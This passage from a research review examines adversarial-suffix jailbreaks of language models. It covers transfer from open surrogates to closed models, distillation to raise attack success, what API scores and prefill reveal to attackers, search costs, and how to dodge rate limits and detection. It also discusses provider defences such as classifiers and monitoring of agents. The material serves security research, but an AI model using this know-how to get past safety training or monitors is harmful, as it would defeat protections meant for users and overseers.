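The last row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it. This fairly measures the danger from an attacker who can try all four, but it overstates how reliable each suffix is. On GPT-4, the three suffixes with separate rates in the table would together have worked on about 65% of requests if their successes were independent. All four together worked on only 46.9%, so they must often have worked on the same requests. Trying more suffixes of the same kind therefore helps less than their individual rates suggest.

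The PaLM-2 results favour the attack even more, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one was harmful. Claude 2's results may partly reflect a content filter that seemed to screen prompts in its chat interface, so they don't show how well the model itself resisted. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working.

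### Vicuna's connection to ChatGPT

GPT-3.5 was the easiest target, and Vicuna had learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, a form of training called distillation. In research on images, attacks carry over much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with Vicuna and GPT-3.5. If so, the danger to a closed model that no open model has imitated is smaller than the GPT-3.5 results suggest.

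Distillation can't fully explain the transfer, though. A suffix computed only on Vicuna succeeded 31.7% of the time on PaLM-2, a Google model that Vicuna did not imitate. The success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% when Guanaco was added to the search, but the higher figure comes from a single suffix, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

Zou and colleagues suggested testing their explanation by distilling Claude and GPT-4 and attacking the copies. They computed suffixes on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers, and those suffixes had the highest average success rate across a group of models they attacked without internal access. But an average over several models doesn't show whether the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

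A longer search on the surrogates doesn't always help. When the researchers searched on four models at once, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates didn't increase. The search had probably begun to fit the suffix to quirks of those four models. An attacker who couldn't test suffixes on the target would have trouble knowing when to stop.

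### Thirteen open models

Transfer looked much less dependable when Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with similar surrogates and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They averaged results over three suffixes for each set of surrogates, so that the method wasn't judged by one lucky suffix. They also used Llama-Guard to judge the answers instead of checking for refusal phrases, and measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the plain request.

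Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The test was easy for the attacker because it used the same requests as the search for suffixes.

All three of those models had undergone preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. These and similar models were hard to break even with access to their weights. Suffixes computed directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. When the researchers searched for suffixes using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions together, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful answers from either. Suffixes computed on one version also failed on the other.

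Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success with a universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both results can be right, because the studies used different judges and Meade and colleagues found that most GCG runs on such models don't produce a good suffix. They don't claim that no transferable suffixes exist. Some of the apparent resistance was also due to GCG being a weak attack, since the later attack by Xiu and colleagues broke every open model they tried, including Gemma-7B.

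Models that had learned to refuse only by copying example answers, including Vicuna and other imitations of aligned models, were much easier to break with suffixes than preference-trained models. They declined most plain harmful requests, so they would have looked almost as safe in an ordinary safety test. A distilled model can therefore learn another model's refusals without learning its resistance to suffixes.

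Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer of suffixes to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They didn't draw firm conclusions about closed models, because a company may have added undisclosed filters or trained its model against published attacks without saying so. Still, the suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 despite its preference training, which fits the idea that its connection to Vicuna made it unusually vulnerable.

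### What a suffix changes inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for internal differences between suffixes that transfer and suffixes that don't. They worked with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Earlier research by Arditi and colleagues had found a "refusal direction" among them:

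refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues used it to define three measures:

- Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request, without a suffix, activates the refusal direction.
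- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that activation.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

If a is the activation for the request alone, a′ is the activation with the suffix, and v is the refusal direction, then

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

where the dot is the dot product, which is larger the further an activation extends along v.

The researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimised for, or 990,000 combinations per model. They then fitted a statistical model to predict success from the three measures. The first three rows below show how much the log-odds of success change when each measure rises by one standard deviation. A value of 3 means the odds are multiplied by about 20.

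| Measure | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Suffix push was the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the strength of the refusal activated by the request itself mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation, so a suffix computed for a question about fraud would not necessarily work better on other questions about fraud.

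A strong correlation with suffix push is not very surprising, because a suffix that prevents a refusal should reduce the signal that leads to one. To test whether push causes transfer, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss on Llama-3.2-1B to reward it. The best of six settings raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, but rewarding push too heavily made the suffixes worse than ordinary ones. Push therefore seems to have some causal effect, but optimising for it still produces few suffixes that work widely.

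Suffixes computed on Llama-3.2-1B, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was so rare that the researchers found no significant predictors of it. If this pattern holds more widely, suffixes will transfer less well from a weakly defended open model to a well-defended closed one than in the other direction. An attacker also can't measure a suffix's push on a closed model's activations, because the API doesn't expose them.

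Ben-Tov and colleagues may be describing the same process. They found that GCG suffixes dominate the model's internal state at the formatting tokens just before the answer and almost eliminate the harmful request's influence there. If the request contributes less to that state, the state should also contain less of the signal for refusal. When they copied activations at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

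The suffixes that dominated those tokens most strongly also worked on the most requests. Rewarding this dominance during the search made suffixes work on up to five times as many requests in some cases, without extra computation. Suppressing it at least halved the attack's success and did little damage to ordinary answers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix universal if it works on many requests to one model, so their results help explain that kind of generality but don't establish that the same suffixes would work on another model.

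### Whether similar models share weaknesses

If suffixes exploit the way a model represents its input, they should carry over best between models with similar representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this for jailbreaks in general on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt, meaning the prompts with the closest activations. For each pair of models they then computed

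similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

A high score means that the two models group the same prompts together, even if their activations contain quite different numbers.

The researchers also gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers to each. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on the other. For less similar pairs, it was only sometimes a good guide. The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

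This result is about prediction and doesn't show how often jailbreaks transfer. Two models that could be jailbroken only by the same few prompts would score very high. Similar models may also have had similar safety training, which alone could produce the correlation.

Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make models more similar. They had one model answer 52,000 harmless instructions, then fine-tuned a model from another family on the answers. To preserve the second model's safety training, they mixed in its own refusals of harmful requests. They never asked the first model anything harmful, so a provider would be unlikely to notice an attacker doing the same.

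They repeated this with three pairs of models. Similarity between Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator transferred better to the imitated model after distillation, as did suffixes that GCG computed on the imitator. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3.5, although the imitated models were all open ones standing in for closed targets.

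Greater similarity may not be the only reason for the improvement. Similarity rose quickly and levelled off early in fine-tuning, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues point out that they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. A model fine-tuned to imitate another also picks up its phrasing, which might help GCG optimise for an opening that the target would naturally write.

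### Models fine-tuned from a public one

A private fine-tuned version of a public model is the most similar target an attacker is likely to find. Tan and colleagues found that GCG suffixes computed on the public model transferred to its fine-tuned versions significantly better than suffixes from unrelated models did. They also found that a linear classifier could use the public model's activations to distinguish between prompts that transferred and prompts that didn't.

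An attacker can train such a classifier without access to the private model, by fine-tuning the public model on unrelated data and recording which suffixes still work. Tan and colleagues' attack uses the classifier to steer the search towards suffixes that should transfer, which helps explain why it did so much better than GCG.

Fine-tuning can also make a model harder to attack. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, adapted open models with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction:

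new weights = W + B × A

where W is an original weight matrix, and B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers in total. Suffix attacks on the adapted models reportedly succeeded less than 0.01% of the time on average. Many companies use LoRA to adapt public models, so the result would be very reassuring if it applied to ordinary adaptations.

However, Du and colleagues trained the correction specifically to defeat suffix searches. The defender chooses a set of trap tokens and trains the model so that the attacker's loss function favours suffixes containing them. The training also keeps the loss on those suffixes high enough that the model should still refuse. A search should then either get stuck on a useless suffix or find a working one whose trap tokens reveal where it came from. Suffix attacks would be expected to fail after such training, so their failure is little evidence of how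 they would fare against a LoRA trained on customer-service conversations.

TrapSuffix also reportedly traced 87.9% of suffixes correctly, and it adds no time to answering a prompt. Du and colleagues report that it still works when the attacker knows the trap tokens. Outside researchers should test this before operators rely on it, because Nasr and colleagues broke many defences that had near-zero published attack success rates.

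A suffix that fails on a new model can still be a useful starting point for another search. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, first searched on one model for a suffix that produces a compliant first word, then continued the search on a second model with the full target text. With the same total number of steps, ordinary GCG succeeded on 19.5% of test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, while searches that started from a suffix found on another model succeeded on between 25% and 30%.

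Starting from a suffix found on Llama-2 itself raised it to 39%, so much of the improvement came from splitting the search into two stages. The rest of the improvement suggests that a suffix found on one model can help in attacking another, even when it doesn't work there unchanged. But the second stage needs the target's gradients, so an attacker can't use this method on a closed model.

### Newer closed models

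Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, tried to learn what successful suffixes have in common. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,686 suffixes from a collection released by Ben-Tov and colleagues, all computed on small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. This network compresses each suffix into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the suffix from that list. After training, it can turn random lists of numbers into new suffixes. It generates 100 in about 0.04 seconds, while one GCG search takes about six minutes.

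The table shows how often at least one of 100 generated suffixes worked on a request. AmpleGCG-Plus is an earlier suffix generator.

| Generator | Models that supplied its suffixes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Llama-2-13B | 98% | 1% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Also Vicuna and Guanaco | not reported | 22% |
| SALSA | Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 | 99% | 45% |

A single suffix succeeds far less often than these rates. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, SALSA succeeded on 96% of requests with 100 suffixes, 73% with 25 and only 5% with one. If every request to GPT-4o were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, a 45% success rate over 100 attempts would mean that each suffix worked about 0.6% of the time. So any given suffix will probably fail on GPT-4o, but an attacker who can send 100 prompts can succeed without a reliable one.

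Making 100 attempts per request also gives the judge 100 chances to err. If it wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless answers as harmful, the attack would appear to succeed on about 39% of requests even if every attempt had failed. Errors on this scale seem less likely because the AmpleGCG-Plus generator also had 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o and scored only 1%. But SALSA's suffixes may produce different kinds of answers, which could be harder to judge. Four researchers rated a small sample of SALSA's successes and found them fairly harmful, but those answers came from Mistral-7B, an open model.

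Rajput and Subramanyam attribute SALSA's advantage to the variety of its training suffixes. This is plausible, because adding two models to AmpleGCG-Plus's sources raised its success on GPT-4o from 1% to 22%. However, SALSA also uses newer source models and a different kind of generator. In addition, about three quarters of its suffixes came from one of its three source models.

They also give a mathematical argument for why the generated suffixes should work:

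difference in average success ≤ distance between the two distributions of suffixes

The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no suffix in common. The inequality is correct but offers little support here, because one distribution is a list of 1,686 particular strings, and a generator that mostly produces new strings is at a distance of nearly 1 from it. At that distance the bound is consistent with almost any success rate, so the case for SALSA depends on its test results.

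GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these transfer studies tests gibberish suffixes on a closed model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is that the readable role-plays of Dumitrescu and colleagues transferred well to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. But different models are likely to understand a role-play in much the same way, so a gibberish suffix could easily do worse on that model.

### Whether better open models make better surrogates

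As open models catch up with closed ones, they might become better surrogates for them. Angell and colleagues cite the platonic representation hypothesis that models trained on different data are converging on similar representations. If this is right, the strongest open and closed models may increasingly share weaknesses, and a shorter lag between them would help attackers.

None of these studies tests the effect of the lag directly, but several results suggest that an attacker doesn't need a surrogate of similar ability. Vicuna was much smaller and weaker than GPT-4, yet a suffix developed on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 for about a third of requests. SALSA's source models have only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and still supplied the material for attacks on GPT-4o. Distillation improved transfer without making the surrogate larger.

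Training a surrogate on the target's answers therefore looks more important than matching the target's ability. But suffixes can fail to transfer even between closely related models, as they did between two sizes of Llama-2. The target's own safety training probably matters at least as much as its relationship to the surrogate. To separate the effects of ability and training data, researchers would need to vary each in the surrogate while holding the other fixed.

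For now, a developer looking for suffixes that threaten its closed model should start with open models trained on that model's answers, even if they are much weaker. It should also use open models from several families, because the attack on GPT-4o that drew on the most varied suffixes did best. Testing only the most capable open model could easily miss suffixes that an attacker would find on a small one.

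## What an API reveals to an attacker and what it gives the defender

An attacker can search for adversarial suffixes directly on a closed model if its API returns enough information to guide the search, so they don't have to rely on suffixes transferring from other models. The argument for ignoring white-box attacks assumes that the API doesn't return enough information, or that getting it costs more than an attacker would accept. That assumption was wrong for some commercial APIs in 2023 and 2024. It is more plausible now because companies have since removed much of this information.

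### Why a number helps more than a refusal

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps, then chooses among them by their loss. An API that returns the loss can therefore give an attacker much of what the weights would provide.

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of opening its answer with "Sure", and changing one token of the suffix doubles that chance. The log-probability rises by 0.69, so an attacker who can see it knows to keep the change. If the API returns only text, the attacker will almost certainly see a refusal both times. They could estimate the two chances by sending each prompt repeatedly, but telling them apart reliably would take roughly 20,000 answers per prompt, and a search has to make a great many such comparisons.

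A refusal can still help an attack such as PAIR, which works with readable prompts, but the refusal's wording doesn't show which of 20 meaningless tokens to replace.

Gradients are less essential than GCG's design suggests. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) compared searches on Vicuna-7B by how many times each had to evaluate the loss. The search without gradients did about 30% better than the original GCG. The same search with gradients needed only about half as many evaluations as GCG, so access to the weights was still an advantage.

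### What different interfaces reveal

APIs differ in how much they return and how much they let a customer control. The table ranks the common options by how well they substitute for gradients. Letting the customer write the start of the model's answer is listed last because it works differently from the others.

| What the API offers | What an attacker gets | Substitute for gradients |
|---|---|---|
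| Final text only | Whether the model refused, and in what words | Poor |
| Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | A score, if the desired opening is among them | Partial |
| Log-probabilities and token biases | A score for any opening | Good |
| Fine-tuning that reports the loss | A noisy score for a whole chosen answer | Good |
| Control over the start of the answer | No score, but often no need for a suffix | Not comparable |

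Developers use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is, for example when it sorts messages into categories. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cohere returned a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, OpenAI returned only the top 20, and some companies returned none. A short list is of limited use to someone trying to make a well-trained model begin its reply with "Sure", because that word may not be on the list when the model is about to refuse.

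Customers can use token biases to make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to ban a word. Combined with log-probabilities, these biases once let a customer work out the probability of any token, however unlikely. A fine-tuning service can reveal a similar number because it reports the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the answer the customer wants.

If an API lets customers write the first words of the answer, an attacker can type in the affirmative opening that GCG searches for a suffix to produce. The attacker doesn't need a score from the API to do this.

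### What attackers have achieved with this access

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported success on all 50 of their harmful requests for every leading model they tested, whether they had access to the model's weights, its log-probabilities or only its text output. Hayase and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 output an exact harmful sentence for 79.6% of their targets, spending at most ten cents on each. Labunets and colleagues used Google's fine-tuning service to compute prompt injections (planted instructions that hijack a model), which succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on Gemini models.

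The perfect scores don't show how much the log-probabilities contributed. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined suffixes with handwritten text, and on GPT-3.5 the handwritten text was enough without any search. For five of the six Claude models in their main results, they relied on writing the start of the model's answer, and for the sixth they transferred an attack from GPT-4 Turbo. They also found several false positives among the judge's verdicts on Claude 2.1.

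The GPT-3.5 result is better evidence for the value of scores, because making a model output an exact sentence is much harder than getting any harmful answer from it. In a test on open models, Hayase and colleagues computed suffixes on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and tried to make the 7-billion version output exact sentences. Transfer alone never worked, while a search that also used the target's scores succeeded 38.8% of the time. GPT-3.5, though, produced 28% of the target sentences before the search had changed anything.

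All these models are now old. The results show what an attacker could do with the information that APIs returned at the time, so their relevance today depends on how much of that information APIs still return.

### What a text box can't accept

Most APIs limit what an attacker can send, even if they don't restrict scores. The customer sends text, which the provider's tokenizer splits into tokens. An attacker's search over tokens can find a sequence that the tokenizer never produces. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, the search finds the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". The attacker therefore can't send the original pair through a text interface, and the suffix that the model receives may not work.

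The restriction helps against attacks that depend entirely on odd tokenizations, such as the one Geh and colleagues designed. But it barely hinders a suffix search, because the attacker can convert each candidate to text and back to tokens, and score only sequences that this conversion leaves unchanged. Hayase and colleagues did this and noticed no effect on their success rate.

Some interfaces have accepted tokens directly. Hayase and colleagues used an OpenAI endpoint that took lists of token numbers, but they avoided relying on this because they wanted results that anyone could reproduce with ordinary text.

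### What companies have withdrawn

OpenAI has gradually reduced access to log-probabilities. According to Hayase and colleagues, it stopped returning them for tokens in the customer's own prompt around September 2023. In March 2024 it changed token biases so that they no longer affected which log-probabilities the API returned. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that this made two earlier query-based attacks ineffective. However, Hayase and colleagues noted in May 2024 that a customer could still recover the log-probabilities at a much higher cost.

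The newest models return even less. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the same restriction applies to any GPT-6 model that reasons before answering. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, but developers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those two may still return log-probabilities. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned them with reasoning off, according to a developer's forum post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*. The evidence on token biases is older. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed them in 2025 as unsupported on the reasoning models.

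It isn't clear that OpenAI restricted log-probabilities for security. Labunets and colleagues describe such restrictions as mitigations, but OpenAI lists the GPT-6 restriction as a compatibility detail and gives no reason. Another forum post, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, points out that log-probabilities have been missing from OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview. In these models, an answer's token probabilities depend on the hidden reasoning before it, which may make them a less useful measure of confidence. A company might also withhold them to make its model harder to copy.

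Anthropic's API didn't return log-probabilities when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it, but it let customers write the start of Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. Anthropic removed the feature with Claude 4.6 in early 2026. In a post in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, the user cormierjohn shows Claude Opus 4.7 also rejecting such a request, with no explanation except that the conversation must end with a user's message. Whatever the motive, the change blocked the method used in most of the successful attacks on Claude in 2024. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still write the start of its answers, because they control the software around it.

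For some accounts, Anthropic also rejects a conversation if the customer has altered messages that came before the model's earlier reasoning. This makes it harder to rewrite the conversation's history and have the model continue from it, but a customer can still send the altered history by discarding the reasoning.

Google's limits on its fine-tuning service are the clearest case of a company restricting a feature because of an attack. Labunets and colleagues told Google about their method in November 2024. In April 2025 Google limited the learning rates that customers could choose and made the service process at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match the reported loss to individual inputs. The researchers warn that such limits can also hurt honest developers, who need detailed control and feedback to train a model well.

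OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and inactive ones in July, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 2027. OpenAI doesn't give security as the reason, and the decision may well be commercial.

Whether Google's current models provide log-probabilities is less certain. According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Gemini doesn't support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. They may still be available through Google's native interface.

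### Scores that remain

New API features can again give attackers numerical scores. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let developers request moderation scores along with a model's answer. These scores come from a separate classifier that rates text for categories of harmful content, so they don't measure how close the aligned model is to complying. They can still help an attacker if a company filters text with the same classifier.

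Hayase and colleagues tested an earlier OpenAI moderation model that also returned scores. After 2,000 requests, they had a single suffix that kept 99.2% of new harmful sentences from being flagged. About a third of the sentences passed without a suffix, so that figure somewhat overstates the attack's effect. Still, the suffix defeated a filter that OpenAI had described as its most robust, and OpenAI charged nothing for the requests. The result doesn't cover the current classifier, which may be harder to fool.

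A company can avoid this problem by blocking content without revealing a score. Anthropic's API for Claude Opus 5 gives the category of a refused request, but not a score. The category helps honest developers understand what went wrong. Attackers can also use it to learn which kind of safeguard to work on, but not whether their last attempt came closer to passing than the one before.

### What a search would cost

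A standard GCG run evaluates about 256,000 candidates. If an attacker sent each one to an API as a 100-token prompt, the run would use 25.6 million input tokens. The table shows the cost at standard 2026 prices.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of 256,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $2.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $51.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $102.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $128.00 |

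Price alone therefore doesn't prevent these attacks, and an efficient search needs far fewer queries. Hayase and colleagues allowed nearly 400 times fewer queries per target on GPT-3.5 than in their tests on open models. The whole GPT-3.5 experiment covered 574 targets and cost $80.

The attacker also pays for the model's answers, which cost more when the model reasons first. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens on Claude Opus 5 and counts hidden reasoning as output. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for every prompt, the search would cost another $3,200. A customer can switch reasoning off on Opus 5 at most settings, but not on its successor, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The cost is enough to deter a casual attacker but not a determined one.

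Missing scores are a far bigger obstacle than price, so hiding them does more to stop this attack than raising prices would. The prices above apply to a search that gets a useful score from each query, and several of the models in the table don't return one. In the earlier example, an attacker with only text needed about 20,000 answers to evaluate one prompt. Evaluating 256,000 candidates that way would take about five billion queries and cost about $2 million at GPT-5.6 Sol's input price, before paying for the answers. A cleverer search might need far fewer queries.

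Rate limits delay an attack somewhat. At a hypothetical but ordinary limit of 500 requests a minute, the standard search would take eight and a half hours. OpenAI limits an organisation's monthly use according to how much it has bought, and the API returns an error when traffic rises too quickly. An attacker can wait out these limits or split the requests between accounts.

The larger risk for the attacker is that the provider notices. A search sends hundreds of thousands of slightly different versions of the same harmful request, most of which the model refuses. This pattern is unusual for a customer, and the provider can close the account long before the search finishes. The fine-tuning attack was harder to spot. Labunets and colleagues found that their fine-tuning jobs were indistinguishable from ordinary ones on the provider's side.

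### What smoothing would cost the provider

Smoothing raises a provider's costs on every prompt. If an average prompt has 1,000 tokens and its answer has 500, one exchange costs 1.4 cents at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Running ten altered copies, as SmoothLLM does, raises that to 14 cents.

The extra spending would exceed the $102 cost of the attacker's search after about 800 prompts. A service that handles a million prompts a day would spend an extra $126,000 a day. List prices overstate the provider's computing costs, but even at a tenth of these prices the extra spending would be $12,600 a day.

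The check that Cao and colleagues propose would be cheaper. With ten copies and ten output tokens from each, it would add about 4.2 cents per prompt, nearly all of it for processing the copies as input.

Random alterations also interfere with caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on the beginning of a prompt it has recently seen. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6 Sol and a twentieth on GPT-6.1 Sol. The saving is large for agents, which resend the same long history at every step. Randomly changing characters throughout that history would prevent the provider from reusing its work. The provider could alter only new text, but then it would have to be sure that the old messages contained no suffix.

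These calculations are a reason to apply smoothing only to suspicious prompts. They also help explain why a provider might prefer a classifier, which can be much smaller than the model it protects and needs to run only once or twice per exchange.

### Defences the attacker can't see

Hidden instructions, filters or rewriting steps may stop a suffix computed on an open model. They protect less against an attacker who searches on the live service, because each response already reflects their effects. If the API returns a score, the search can adapt to a hidden paraphraser even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. Hayase and colleagues conclude that defences which only prevent transfer won't stop query-based attacks. They add that a perplexity filter would catch their own suffixes if these were left unmodified.

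OpenAI and Anthropic now use classifiers on some kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI's classifiers for cyber and biological misuse check GPT-5.6's answers as the model generates them, and sometimes hold the text back for several seconds while they review it. OpenAI acknowledges that they occasionally block legitimate work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it described six new probes to detect cyber misuse and suggested that it might soon start blocking it in real time. Claude Opus 5, released that July, has classifiers that refuse requests on cybersecurity grounds, and developers can have refused requests sent automatically to the older Opus 4.8.

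A classifier that reads the answer is a useful complement to refusal training. A suffix can suppress the model's refusal, but the harmful answer still has to be readable for the attacker to use it, so the classifier has something to detect. An answer in cipher may get past it. These classifiers also cover only selected dangers, so for a request about fraud, for example, the provider may rely mainly on the model's own refusal.

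### Watching for a search

A provider can examine many queries together, unlike any of the defences in the research on suffixes. SmoothLLM, for example, processes each prompt separately. A provider that keeps records can notice that one customer has sent thousands of near-copies of a refused request, and can act even if it would have allowed each one on its own.

OpenAI asks companies that build products on its models to attach a stable identifier for each of their users. Without one, an attacker's queries could be hard to pick out from those of the product's other users. Since June 2026, OpenAI has also shown these companies which identifiers had requests blocked. On GPT-6 Astra, another system monitors agents as they work and can stop a conversation for review. It is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, but it might also catch an agent hijacked by planted text.

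Monitoring of this kind is much better at stopping a search for a suffix than at stopping the use of one already found, because a person who copies a working suffix from a website needs to send it only once. Someone trying 100 ready-made suffixes, as in the SALSA experiments on GPT-4o, falls between these two cases, and whether the provider notices depends on how quickly it reacts to repeated refusals.

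### Adding noise to the feedback

A provider could also make the feedback less reliable, which already contains some unintended randomness. Hayase and colleagues scored the same prompt 1,000 times on GPT-3.5 and found that the log-probability of the target varied with a standard deviation of 0.068. That was far too small to disrupt their search, in which the best and worst candidates under consideration usually differed by at least 3. About 90% of the prompts they found worked again on a retry.

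Deliberate noise could be larger, but an attacker can average it out. If each score has random noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n scores has

remaining noise = σ / √n

With σ = 3, the attacker would need 100 queries per candidate to reduce the noise to 0.3. The $102 search would then cost about $10,000 and be much easier to notice. But scores this noisy would be almost useless to honest developers too, so a provider might as well return none.

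Randomness in the text itself harms honest users less. On GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let customers change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. An attacker therefore can't set it to zero to get the most repeatable answers, so small improvements in a suffix should be harder to detect. But as with SmoothLLM, randomness also helps an attacker who keeps resending a fairly good suffix.

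Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports using smoothing or paraphrasing in these 2025 and 2026 descriptions of their safeguards. Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing on Gemini 2.0, but that isn't evidence that Google deployed it. A provider could be rewriting prompts without announcing it, at least for the few that look suspicious. Rewriting all prompts would be hard to keep secret, because customers whose requests depend on exact wording would soon notice.
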